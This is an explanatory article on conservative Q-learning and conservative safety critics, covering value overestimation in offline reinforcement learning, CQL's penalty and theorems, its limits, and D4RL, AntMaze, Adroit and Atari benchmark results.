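# Conservative Q-learning and conservative safety critics: pessimistic value estimates for offline learning and safe exploration

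## Why agents overrate actions they have rarely tried

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game learns from rewards which actions to take. To choose well, the agent must estimate how much reward each action will bring. Its estimates are least reliable for actions it has seldom or never tried, and ordinary reinforcement learning systematically overrates those actions. Two methods counter this error by building caution into the estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced the first in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for agents that learn from a fixed body of recorded data. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues adapted it in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), for agents that learn by acting and could do damage while learning.

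### States, rewards and the Q-function

At each step the agent observes a state s (such as a robot's position and speed), takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. This is a Markov decision process, because the probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and action. The agent picks actions using a policy π, usually a probability distribution over the actions available in each state. Its task is to find the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

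The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Given an accurate Q-function for the best policy, an agent can act well by taking the highest-valued action in every state. Q-learning builds the estimate with an update called the Bellman backup:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose a delivery robot stands at a doorway. Going through earns a reward of 1 and leads to a hallway, where the best action is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the backup sets the value of going through to 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

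The backup thus computes one estimate from another, which is called bootstrapping. In small problems, a table can hold all the values, and repeated backups converge to the true values given enough experience of every action. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table, and training reduces the gap between its output and the backup's target (the Bellman error). Many systems also train a second network, the actor, to choose actions with high Q-values. In these actor-critic methods, the actor's choice replaces the maximum in the backup.

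### How the maximum turns noise into optimism

Suppose the hallway has three actions, each truly worth 10, with estimates of 9.5, 10 and 10.5. The errors average to zero, but the backup uses the maximum, 10.5. It therefore values the doorway at 1 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 10.45 instead of 10. A room one step before the doorway, with no reward of its own, gets 9.405 instead of 9, and the overestimate carries back along the route in the same way.

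These numbers are what one should expect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m actions of equal true value whose estimates carry random errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.5 for three actions and about 0.82 for ten. They also proved a lower bound that holds whatever the source of the errors. If the estimates are right on average across the actions but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

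In practice, overestimation errors differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better. If every value were too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change and the policy would be no worse. van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on Atari games with DQN, the algorithm that first combined Q-learning with a deep network. In some games, DQN's estimates rose far above the rewards its policy collected, and its scores dropped when the overestimation began. They proposed Double DQN, which uses one network to pick the action and another to value it, so the second may not repeat an overestimate made by the first. Double DQN brought the estimates much closer to the true values and raised scores on several games, though *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it as a partial fix.

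### Why a fixed dataset makes it worse

All of this can happen to an online agent, which keeps acting while it learns. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset and has no further contact with the environment. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset is called the behaviour policy, written π_β. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of health care, where letting a half-trained program treat patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals have records of what physicians did and how their patients fared.

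An online agent that overrates an action will try it, get a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that such errors can help, because they lead the agent to places it knows little about. van Hasselt and colleagues are more doubtful, because deliberate optimism gives a bonus to uncertain actions, whereas these errors appear after an update, when the agent has no sign that anything is uncertain. An offline agent can't try the action, so it never gets the reward that would correct its estimate.

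Every state used in the backup comes from a recorded transition, but the next action a′ is chosen by maximizing the network's estimates over all possible actions. The network was trained only on actions that π_β took. When an action is rare or absent in the data for a given state, the network extrapolates, and its estimate may be far too low or far too high. Because the backup uses the highest estimate, it selects the overestimates and leaves out the underestimates.

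Suppose the dataset contains only two of the hallway's three actions, and the network happens to output 14 for the third. The backup then gives the doorway a value of 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6, and every recorded trip through the doorway trains the network towards that value. More trips of the same kind only make the network fit the wrong value more closely.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound on how errors accumulate. The total error after a round of backups is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the largest error at the next state. If each round can add an error of δ, the bound grows towards δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ for γ = 0.9 and 100δ for γ = 0.99. δ is likely to be large for unfamiliar actions because training never directly reduces their error.

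Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much this hurts performance in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on three kinds of fixed data, and in each case the offline agent did far worse than the agent that had collected the data. In the most telling case, two agents learned side by side with the same algorithm from the same growing store of experience, but only one of them chose the actions. The other agent fell well behind in every trial, and its value estimates became unstable. In another case, the data came from an expert, and the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert had never taken, because the Q-function overrated them.

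Experiments by Kumar and colleagues in 2019 point to the same cause. On expert data for a simulated running robot, a standard algorithm earned negative returns while its Q-values rose to enormous positive numbers, and larger datasets did not fix the problem. On data from a random policy, ordinary reinforcement learning often did well, because a random policy tries all actions equally often and so none of them is rare in the data. The important property of a dataset is its coverage, meaning how well it includes the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

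Ordinary Q-learning sometimes works offline. Levine and colleagues cite a system that learned robotic grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice online still improved it considerably. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) reports that double Q-learning and related techniques, the usual fixes for overestimation online, reduce it only slightly offline. This is unsurprising because a second network trained on the same records has no more evidence about a missing action than the first. Recent work still treats the problem as central. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same account of how errors are selected and propagated, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another way to steer backups towards actions with less uncertain values.

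### Reward under a limit on failure

An agent that overrates an action's reward wastes effort, but if it overrates the action's safety, it can break the robot it controls. One could subtract a penalty from the reward for every dangerous step, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot repeatedly left the zone. With a coefficient of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

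A constrained Markov decision process avoids the guesswork by keeping reward and safety separate. It adds one or more cost functions and sets a limit on each. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay within the limits. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a single cost, which is 1 in a state of catastrophic failure and 0 in any other state. Failure ends the episode, so an episode's total cost is either 0 or 1, and the average total cost is the probability of failure. This probability must stay at or below a limit χ. With χ = 0.1, the designer accepts up to one failed episode in ten on average.

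An agent that receives only this binary signal cannot avoid every failure. Until the first failure, every entry in its data is 0, so an estimate of zero danger everywhere fits the data perfectly, and the agent cannot tell dangerous states from safe ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore state that zero failures is impossible in purely online training, and they aim for a low failure rate. Earlier methods got around this with extra knowledge: a function that reports whether a state is safe, a backup controller known to be safe, or a list of all the unsafe states. Records of someone else's failures would also help.

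### What researchers tried before 2020

For offline learning, the main idea was to keep the policy close to the data, as Fujimoto and colleagues did with BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning). A generative model trained on the dataset produces several candidate actions similar to those the behaviour policy took in the current state. A second network adjusts each candidate within a small range, and BCQ chooses the one with the highest Q-value. With one candidate and no adjustment, BCQ imitates the data, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the range of adjustment grow. It matched or beat the behaviour policy in all their tests, but plain imitation did better on expert data.

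Keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy works badly when the data are poor. Levine and colleagues describe a corridor in which the behaviour policy nearly always steps left while the goal lies to the right. A policy that must resemble it will rarely reach the goal, but one that may take any action found in the data, however rare, can step right every time. BEAR, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses this second rule. On a million transitions from a half-trained policy, BEAR beat BCQ, whose results were often close to those of imitation, but BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on several Atari games, which have discrete actions, using data from a single policy. The algorithms performed worse than both that policy and a DQN agent that learned online.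 A version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

In safety research, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, similarly limits how far the policy may move in one update. It caps the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at a small number δ. Because a nearby policy visits similar states, data from the old policy can be used to predict the cost of the new one. After an update, the cost can exceed its limit by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing the action with the new policy. This guarantee is loose, since the factor multiplying ε is about 1,400 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. In simulation, CPO did much better than the guarantee and held costs close to the limit. Researchers still extend the method, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

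Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, tied safety to whether the agent can undo its actions. Their agent learns one policy for the task and another for returning to the start. Before taking an action the task policy proposes, the agent checks the reset policy's Q-value for it. If the value is below a threshold, the agent heads back to the start instead. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of human interventions needed by 78 per cent without increasing the time to a solution. A simulated arm pushing a puck matched the reward from standard training with half the interventions, but learned somewhat more slowly.

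Eysenbach and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem, an agent too cautious to explore. They trained several Q-functions at once and compared rules for combining their values. One rule stopped the agent if any Q-function gave a value below the threshold. In the grid world, both this rule and a plain average prevented exploration when the threshold was high. In the continuous tasks, the choice of rule made little difference.

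The two 2020 methods take a simpler approach and build caution into the estimates themselves. Where data are scarce, conservative Q-learning adds a penalty that makes the agent underestimate reward, and a conservative safety critic reverses the penalty so that the agent overestimates danger. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so lowering the values of unfamiliar actions leads it to choose one the data support. But a pessimistic error can last longer than an optimistic one. An online agent that overrates an action will soon try it and discover the error, while one that underrates it may never collect the experience needed to correct the estimate.

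## How conservative Q-learning lowers the value of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps the Bellman backup and changes the quantity that training minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes only the Bellman error. CQL adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ and raises the values of actions that appear in the data. In full, Kumar and colleagues train the Q-function to minimize

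α · ( E_{a∼μ}[Q(s, a)] − E_{a∼π_β}[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − backup)²]

Here E is an average over the states in the dataset, and the subscript shows where the actions come from. Minimizing the objective lowers the values of actions drawn from μ and, because of the minus sign, raises the values of recorded actions. The squared term is the Bellman error, which covers only recorded transitions. The weight α sets how much the penalty counts relative to the Bellman error, and α = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning.

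The Bellman error keeps the penalty from lowering every value. If the penalty moves the value of a recorded action away from its backup, the squared error grows and counteracts the change. Levine and colleagues describe such actions as "anchored". The Bellman error isn't computed for actions missing from the data, so the penalty should mostly lower the values of unfamiliar actions, provided α is well chosen.

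The penalty applies only to states in the dataset. This is enough for training, because only the next action in a backup can be unfamiliar. CQL also needs no model of the behaviour policy, since the recorded actions are already samples from it. BCQ and BEAR require training such a model, and a poor one weakens them.

### The solution in a table

Suppose a table stores a separate value for every state and action, so that changing one value leaves the others alone. The part of the objective that involves one action a in one state s is then

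α · μ(a|s) · Q − α · π_β(a|s) · Q + ½ · π_β(a|s) · (Q − backup)²

The squared error carries the weight π_β(a|s) because that is how often the action occurs in the data for this state. At the minimum the slope is zero:

α · (μ(a|s) − π_β(a|s)) + π_β(a|s) · (Q − backup) = 0

Dividing by π_β(a|s) and rearranging gives the value that CQL assigns:

Q(s, a) = backup − α · ( μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 )

When an action is more frequent under μ than in the data, the ratio exceeds 1 and the value falls below the ordinary backup. The value rises above the backup when the action is more frequent in the data, and equals it when the two frequencies match.

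Take a problem with one state, one step and two actions. Action A makes up 90% of the data and action B makes up 10%. Let μ be uniform and α = 0.5.

| Action | Share of data | Share under μ | Backup | Adjustment | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.22 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The penalty switches the agent's choice from B to A, as it would for any α above 0.225. This prevents a mistake if the few trials of B went well by luck and B is really worth 0.5, but if B is really worth 2, the agent gets only half the reward it could have had. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on how often each action occurs.

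It also ignores how many records there are. In a dataset of ten records, B occurs once and its value of 2 is a guess. In a dataset of a million, B occurs 100,000 times and the value is almost certainly right, yet the penalty is still 2. Kumar and colleagues suggest a modification that divides the penalty by n(s, a), the number of times the action occurs in that state:

Q(s, a) = backup − α · ( μ(a|s) − π_β(a|s) ) / n(s, a)

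This penalty fades as evidence accumulates. The standard version lacks this property, so a designer with more data has to lower α by hand.

### Choosing which actions to push down

A uniform μ applies part of the penalty to actions whose values are already low, which no agent would choose. Actions with high estimates do the harm, so Kumar and colleagues make μ depend on the Q-function. They choose the μ that maximizes the average value, and train Q to minimize the objective under that μ. Maximizing the average value alone would put all of μ's probability on the highest-valued action, so they add a regularization term to prevent this.

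In the main version, CQL(H), the regularizer is the entropy H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) log μ(a), which is larger when μ spreads its probability over more actions. For a given state, the problem is to choose μ to maximize

Σ μ(a) · Q(a) − Σ μ(a) · log μ(a)

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the slope for each μ(a) to zero gives Q(a) − log μ(a) − 1 = λ, where λ is a constant that enforces the sum. So log μ(a) equals Q(a) minus a constant, and

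μ(a) = exp Q(a) / Z, where Z = Σ exp Q(a)

This is the softmax distribution, in which actions with higher values get exponentially more probability. Since log μ(a) = Q(a) − log Z, substituting it back leaves only log Z. The objective of CQL(H) is therefore

α · E[ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − E_{a∼π_β}[Q(s, a)] ] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − backup)²]

The log-sum-exp term acts as a soft maximum. For values of 1 and 2 it equals about 2.31, a little above the true maximum. Its slope with respect to each Q(a) is the softmax probability of that action, so minimizing the term pushes down the highest values most strongly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this push as uniform, which is correct for a uniform μ but not for the log-sum-exp.

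In the two-action example, CQL(H) with α = 0.5 gives A a value of about 1.15 and B about 0.63. The choice still switches from B to A, but B loses less value than it did under a uniform μ, because its softmax probability falls with its value and weakens the downward push. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the soft maximum's concentration on high-valued actions as the reason it is easier to control in practice than the plain average. The paper uses the form τ · log E_{a∼μ}[exp(Q/τ)], which is close to the highest value among the candidates when the temperature τ is low and close to their average when it is high.

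Another version, CQL(ρ), keeps μ close to a reference distribution ρ by subtracting the KL divergence between them. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign, which would reward μ for moving away.) The resulting μ(a) is proportional to ρ(a) · exp Q(a). Kumar and colleagues use the previous policy as ρ, so the penalty falls on actions the agent was already likely to take, most heavily on those with high values. They found this version more stable when actions have many dimensions, as with a 24-jointed robotic hand. A third version, CQL(var), also penalizes the variance of Q across the actions in a state.

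### The training loop and the choice of α

Each training step draws a batch of recorded transitions, computes their backups and updates the Q-network to reduce the CQL objective. An actor-critic version then updates the actor, with a bonus for keeping the policy random. Kumar and colleagues built CQL on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and on QR-DQN, a relative of DQN, for Atari games. Adding CQL to these algorithms took about 20 lines of code.

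With a few discrete actions, the program can compute the log-sum-exp exactly. When actions are continuous, as with a robot's joint movements, the sum becomes an integral that the program must estimate. At each state, it samples ten actions uniformly and ten from the current policy, divides each exp Q(s, a) by the probability density with which it drew that action, and averages the results. This division, called importance sampling, keeps frequently sampled actions from counting too much. The estimate becomes noisy in high-dimensional action spaces, so CQL(ρ), which doesn't need it, trained more steadily there.

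α has no natural scale. In the tabular formula, the penalty is in the same units as the reward, so multiplying all rewards by 10 makes a fixed α ten times weaker in relative terms. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, practitioners often fix α somewhere between 1 and 10. Kumar and colleagues used 5 when they fixed it on simulated robots, and values from 0.5 to 4 on Atari, with the larger value for the smallest dataset.

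They also describe a way to tune α during training. The designer sets a budget τ (a different quantity from the temperature above) for the gap between the soft maximum of the Q-values and the average value of the recorded actions. Training then solves

min over Q, max over α ≥ 0, of α · (gap − τ) + ½ · Bellman error

α rises when the gap exceeds τ, which strengthens the penalty, and falls towards zero when the gap is below τ. Adjusting α this way did better than fixing it at 5 in the paper's comparisons, especially in mazes.

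The designer still has to choose τ, and the Q-values are very sensitive to it. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and Q-values fell to about minus one million. With τ = 10, the values on some datasets of human demonstrations rose above a million, while τ = 5 kept them under control. Kumar and colleagues chose τ by looking at the predicted values on recorded data, so they did not have to run the policy, which offline learning rules out.

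With discrete actions, a low τ can make the budget impossible to meet. The log-sum-exp is the maximum of average value plus entropy over all choices of μ, including μ = π_β, so the gap is at least the entropy of the behaviour policy. If τ is below that entropy, no Q-function can meet the budget and α keeps rising. Something similar may have contributed to the runaway values at τ = 2, although those tests used continuous actions.

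### Lower bounds on value

Kumar and colleagues prove six theorems about CQL. The first concerns a simpler objective with no term that raises the values of recorded actions. When the Q-values are stored in a table, the solution is Q(s, a) = backup − α · μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s), which is below the backup for every action that has positive probability under μ.

A low estimate at one step also lowers the estimates at earlier steps through the backups. In the theorems, the operator (I − γP^π)⁻¹ adds up these effects, where P^π describes how the agent moves between states and actions under policy π. Applying the operator to a quantity gives its expected discounted total along the agent's future path. For example, a constant c at every step becomes c/(1 − γ).

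Theorem 3.1 bounds the learned value Q̂ of every action in every recorded state. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q^π(s, a) − α · (I − γP^π)⁻¹[μ/π_β](s, a) + (I − γP^π)⁻¹[C · R_max / ((1 − γ)√n)](s, a)

Q^π is the true value, R_max is the largest possible reward, and n is the number of records of the state and action. C depends on δ and on how noisy the rewards and transitions are. The last term is the sampling error, the amount by which a finite dataset might inflate an action's estimated value. A large enough α outweighs this error, so no action's estimated value exceeds its true value. With a perfect estimate of the backup, any α above zero is enough.

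That is more pessimism than an agent needs, because the agent acts on the value of its policy and not on every value in the table. Theorem 3.2 restores the term that raises recorded actions, and sets μ equal to the policy π under evaluation. It bounds V̂(s), the average of the learned values over the actions that π would choose:

V̂(s) ≤ V^π(s) − α · (I − γP^π)⁻¹[χ²](s) + (I − γP^π)⁻¹[C · R_max / ((1 − γ)√n)](s)

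Here n counts records of the state, and χ² measures how far the policy is from the behaviour policy:

χ²(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · ( π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 ) = Σ_a ( π(a|s) − π_β(a|s) )² / π_β(a|s)

The penalty is a sum of squares, so it never raises the policy's value, and it is zero only if the policy matches the data. Kumar and colleagues call this quantity D_CQL. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identified it as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure in statistics. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) later proved the same identity, apparently independently. The divergence divides by the behaviour policy's probability of each action, which is why CQL penalizes rare actions so heavily.

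In the two-action example, a policy that chooses evenly between A and B has χ² = 1.78. With α = 0.5, CQL underestimates its value by 0.89, giving 0.61 instead of 1.5. A policy that always takes B has χ² = 9, so CQL underestimates its value by 4.5.

Theorem 3.2 gives a tighter bound than Theorem 3.1, but when values are stored in a table, its extra term doesn't change the ranking of actions. It adds α to every value at each step, or α/(1 − γ) in total. With a neural network, the term also affects the policy, because changing one value changes others. Kumar and colleagues mostly got lower returns when they left the term out.

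"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also shows that CQL must raise the values of actions drawn from the behaviour policy, π_β, for the lower bound to hold for every policy. If a designer instead raised values under another distribution ν, perhaps to favour the better demonstrators in a mixed dataset, the penalty would increase the estimated value of some policy, such as one that follows ν half the time and π_β the other half.

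Theorem 3.3 deals with the fact that the actor lags behind the Q-function. CQL(H) penalizes actions according to the softmax of the current Q-values, while the actor may have a somewhat different policy. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two policies, meaning the greatest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. The actor's value is still a lower bound if

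χ² of the softmax policy ≥ ε · (its largest ratio to π_β)

In the two-action example under CQL(H), the softmax policy takes B about 37% of the time, and the condition allows ε up to about 0.22. Kumar and colleagues cite this theorem as their reason for training the actor at a tenth of the Q-network's learning rate. But the condition requires the actor to be close to the softmax policy, and a slow-learning actor can also fall behind a Q-function that changes fast.

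### From low values to a better policy

Low values help only if unfamiliar actions end up lower than familiar ones. Theorem 3.4 shows that, for a large enough α, CQL widens the difference between the average value of recorded actions and that of actions drawn from μ:

E_{π_β}[Q̂] − E_μ[Q̂] > E_{π_β}[Q] − E_μ[Q]

Q here is the value that exact backups would give. In the example with a uniform μ, the average over recorded actions is 1.1 before and after the penalty, while the average over μ falls from 1.5 to 0.61. The first average minus the second therefore rises from −0.4 to +0.49. Kumar and colleagues call this property gap expansion. It means that a network has to overestimate the value of an unfamiliar action by more before the policy changes. They also observed gap expansion in trained networks.

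Theorem 3.5 describes the policy that does best under CQL's own estimates. It is the policy that maximizes

J(π, M̂) − α/(1 − γ) · E[χ²(s)]

M̂ is the empirical decision process, a model in which transitions and rewards occur as often as in the dataset. J is the expected return, and the average is over the states the policy visits in M̂. CQL is therefore a method for staying near the data, although it never restricts the actor directly.

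For the one-step example, this objective has a simple solution:

π(a) = π_β(a) · ( 1 + (backup − average backup) / 2α )

With α = 0.5, the best policy takes B 19% of the time, compared with 10% in the data. At α = 0.05 the best policy always takes B, and as α grows it approaches the behaviour policy. If B is actually worth 2, the policy with α = 0.5 earns 1.19, slightly more than the behaviour policy's 1.1. If B is worth nothing, it earns 0.81 against 0.9, so staying close to the data limits the loss without preventing it.

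Theorem 3.6 bounds such losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π* satisfies J(π*, M) ≥ J(π_β, M) − ζ in the real environment M, where

ζ = 2 · ( C_r/(1 − γ) + γ · R_max · C_T/(1 − γ)² ) · E[ √(|A|/n(s)) · √(χ²(s) + 1) ] − ( J(π*, M̂) − J(π_β, M̂) )

C_r and C_T are constants for noise in the rewards and transitions, |A| is the number of actions, and n(s) is the number of records of state s. The first part is the possible harm from sampling error. The subtracted part is the improvement measured in the data, which is at least α/(1 − γ) times the average χ². If the improvement is larger than the possible harm, ζ is negative and the learned policy is better than the behaviour policy. If ζ is positive, the theorem only limits how much worse the learned policy can be.

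The guarantee in Theorem 3.6 doesn't cover every use of the penalty. It applies when μ matches the policy under evaluation and the agent maximizes the value of the whole policy. In the first version of the example, a greedy agent instead takes the highest entry in a table built with a uniform μ, so it always chooses A and earns 1. If B is worth 2, that is less than the 1.1 the behaviour policy earns.

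### Where the guarantees stop

The tabular proofs assume that every action has nonzero probability in the data at every recorded state, but CQL is mainly meant to handle actions missing from the data. If B made up 1% of the data in the example, a uniform μ would lower its value by 24.5. If B never occurred, the ratio μ/π_β would divide by zero. With no squared-error term for B to counter the penalty, B's value would fall without limit. The log-sum-exp version slows this fall, because B's softmax probability shrinks along with its value, but it has no finite minimum either.

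Kumar and colleagues mention that one can clip values to within 2R_max/(1 − γ) of zero. In practice, a neural network also limits how far the value of a missing action falls, because it estimates that value from similar actions in the data. How low the value goes then depends on the network and on how long it trains, which the tabular formulas don't describe. Theorem 3.1 also requires μ to propose only actions that appear in the data, so the theorems cover rare actions much better than absent ones.

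Choosing an α that meets the conditions is also difficult. Theorem 3.2 gives a lower bound whenever

α > C · R_max/(1 − γ) · max over states of 1/√n(s) · 1/χ²(s)

A designer doesn't know C, which depends on the noise in the environment. Suppose that C and R_max are both 1, γ is 0.99 and a state has 100 records. Then α must exceed 5.6 if χ² is 1.78 in that state, and 100 if χ² is 0.1. As the policy approaches the behaviour policy, χ² goes to zero and the required α grows without limit. The penalty then has almost no effect, so it can't offset errors in the data. Those errors tend to be smallest for the actions the data contain most often, which makes the problem less serious. But a designer still can't compute in advance a single α that satisfies the condition for every policy that training might produce.

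A very large α isn't a safe default either. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound how far a family of related methods can fall short of the best policy. With CQL's ordinary one-step backup, and leaving out sampling error, every term in their bound is multiplied by α. The bound also contains ratios such as π/π_β, which can grow without limit as the policy moves away from the data. A larger α shrinks these ratios by keeping the policy closer to the data, but it also scales up the whole bound. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that CQL gets worse as α rises, but it also doesn't guarantee that more pessimism brings the agent closer to the best policy.

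The practical objective also doesn't guarantee that the estimate for each action is conservative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that Theorem 3.2 bounds only the value of the policy. In the example, A's estimate rises from 1 to 1.22. If A's true value is 1, CQL has made the agent overestimate it, and a system that uses the estimate to decide whether A is good enough could make a mistake.

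The results weaken further when neural networks replace tables. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear functions, with an α large enough to make up for values that the function can't represent. They also extend it to neural networks under the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats a very wide network as nearly linear during small training steps. These bounds hold for an average over states. Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to later work. The formula in Theorem 3.6 depends on the number of actions and the number of records of each state, so it gives no useful number for a robot with continuous movements, which has infinitely many possible actions and almost never returns to exactly the same state.

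*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives the first analysis of how much data CQL needs when Q-values are not stored in a table. It also proves that realizability, Bellman completeness and partial coverage are not sufficient, even together. Realizability means that the learner can represent the true Q-function of the best policy. Bellman completeness means that, for any function the learner can represent, it can also represent that function's Bellman backup. Partial coverage means that the data include what the best policy would do, though not necessarily everything else.

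In their counterexample, the learner first chooses between two actions. One gives a reward with probability ½ and the other with probability ½ + Δ, and each leads to its own large group of intermediate states. The learner has only four candidate Q-functions, one of them correct, and the data cover the best policy well. But the records are separate transitions, and the candidates give the same value to every intermediate state. To find out where each first action leads, the learner must either detect the tiny difference in reward probability, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or see the same intermediate state in two different records. When Δ is small and there are many states, both require a lot of data. So even with only four candidates, the learner may be unable to tell which policy is safe to use. Liu and colleagues' positive results, including the one for CQL, need further assumptions,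 such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best.

CQL also uses the same α in every state. In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a maze where this causes failures. In the narrow hallways, nearly all the recorded moves were towards the goal, and any other move risked hitting a wall. In the wide rooms, where wandering was harmless, the recorded moves were close to random. Even with the α that worked best in live trials, CQL copied the random moves in the rooms and got stuck there. With a lower α, it got through the rooms but hit the walls in the hallways. They also proved that when the amount a policy should depart from the data varies greatly between states, even the best single α may allow only limited safe improvement over the behaviour policy.

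## How conservative Q-learning performed on benchmarks, then and since

Because the theorems don't cover CQL as people usually train it, the evidence for it is mainly experimental. Kumar and colleagues ran most of their experiments on D4RL, a collection released the same year of offline datasets for simulated robots and mazes. D4RL rescales returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. For the one-legged Hopper, a random policy earns about −20 points and an expert policy about 3,234, according to Kim and Oh's reference values, so an average return of 1,866 becomes a score of 58.

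A dataset's name gives the robot and the policy that collected the data. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-expert" and "random-expert" datasets combine the two kinds they name. "Mixed" data, which later papers call "medium-replay", contain everything an agent recorded while training to the medium level.

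Kumar and colleagues averaged CQL's scores over four training runs with different random seeds. For the walking and running robots, they compared CQL with the D4RL paper's scores for plain imitation of the data, soft actor-critic without any penalty, BEAR, and two versions of BRAC, which penalizes a policy for moving away from the behaviour policy.

| Dataset | Imitation | Best other rival | CQL(H) |
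|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| hopper-medium | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| halfcheetah-random-expert | 1.3 | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| hopper-random-expert | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| antmaze-large-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| pen-cloned | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

On data from a single policy, CQL was usually close to the best rival, sometimes a little below it. The large gains came from combined data, especially random-expert data, where CQL was the only method to score above 90 on all three robots. Imitation copies the random half as faithfully as the expert half, while a method that learns values can in principle pick out the expert's actions, provided that errors in valuing unfamiliar actions don't prevent it. CQL had no such advantage on hopper-medium-expert, where imitation already reached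 expert level.

Some of the printed comparisons are unreliable. Each of the five rival methods has the same score on walker2d-mixed as on walker2d-medium-expert, which looks like a copying error, so at least one of CQL's two large wins on these tasks is measured against the wrong baseline scores. The tables also omit the spread across the four runs.

### Mazes, hands and Atari

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal, so the score is the percentage of successful attempts. The recorded routes don't solve the task directly, so the agent has to join pieces of several. CQL reached the goal in 61.2% and 53.7% of attempts in the two medium mazes, and in about 15% in the two large ones. Kumar and colleagues write that no other method scored above zero on the harder mazes, but their table lists BEAR at 8% on one of the medium ones.

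This result depended on the version of CQL. CQL(ρ), which concentrates the penalty on the previous policy's actions, had a success rate of about 5% in the medium mazes. Fixing α at 5 instead of adjusting it during training cut the success rate from 53% to 21% in one medium maze and from 15% to 2% in one large maze.

The Adroit tasks use a simulated hand with 24 joints and a small number of human demonstrations. On pen-human, where the hand must turn a pen, CQL(ρ) scored 55.8 and imitation 34.4. On pen-cloned, whose data come partly from a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations, both versions of CQL scored well below imitation. On the other three tasks (opening a door, hammering a nail and moving a ball), every CQL score was below 10. The paper's claim that CQL scored two to nine times as high as the next best offline method is less impressive than it sounds, because several of the scores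 are close to zero. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm must move several objects in sequence, CQL beat imitation on all three datasets, with scores of 44 to 51 against 34 to 48.

The Atari tests best isolate the effect of the penalty, because Kumar and colleagues added it to QR-DQN and left that algorithm's other settings alone. They trained on 1% or 10% of the experience that a DQN agent had collected while learning. With 1%, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for QR-DQN, and 61 on Breakout, compared with 8. It also beat REM, a method that trains on random mixtures of several value estimates, on all five games.

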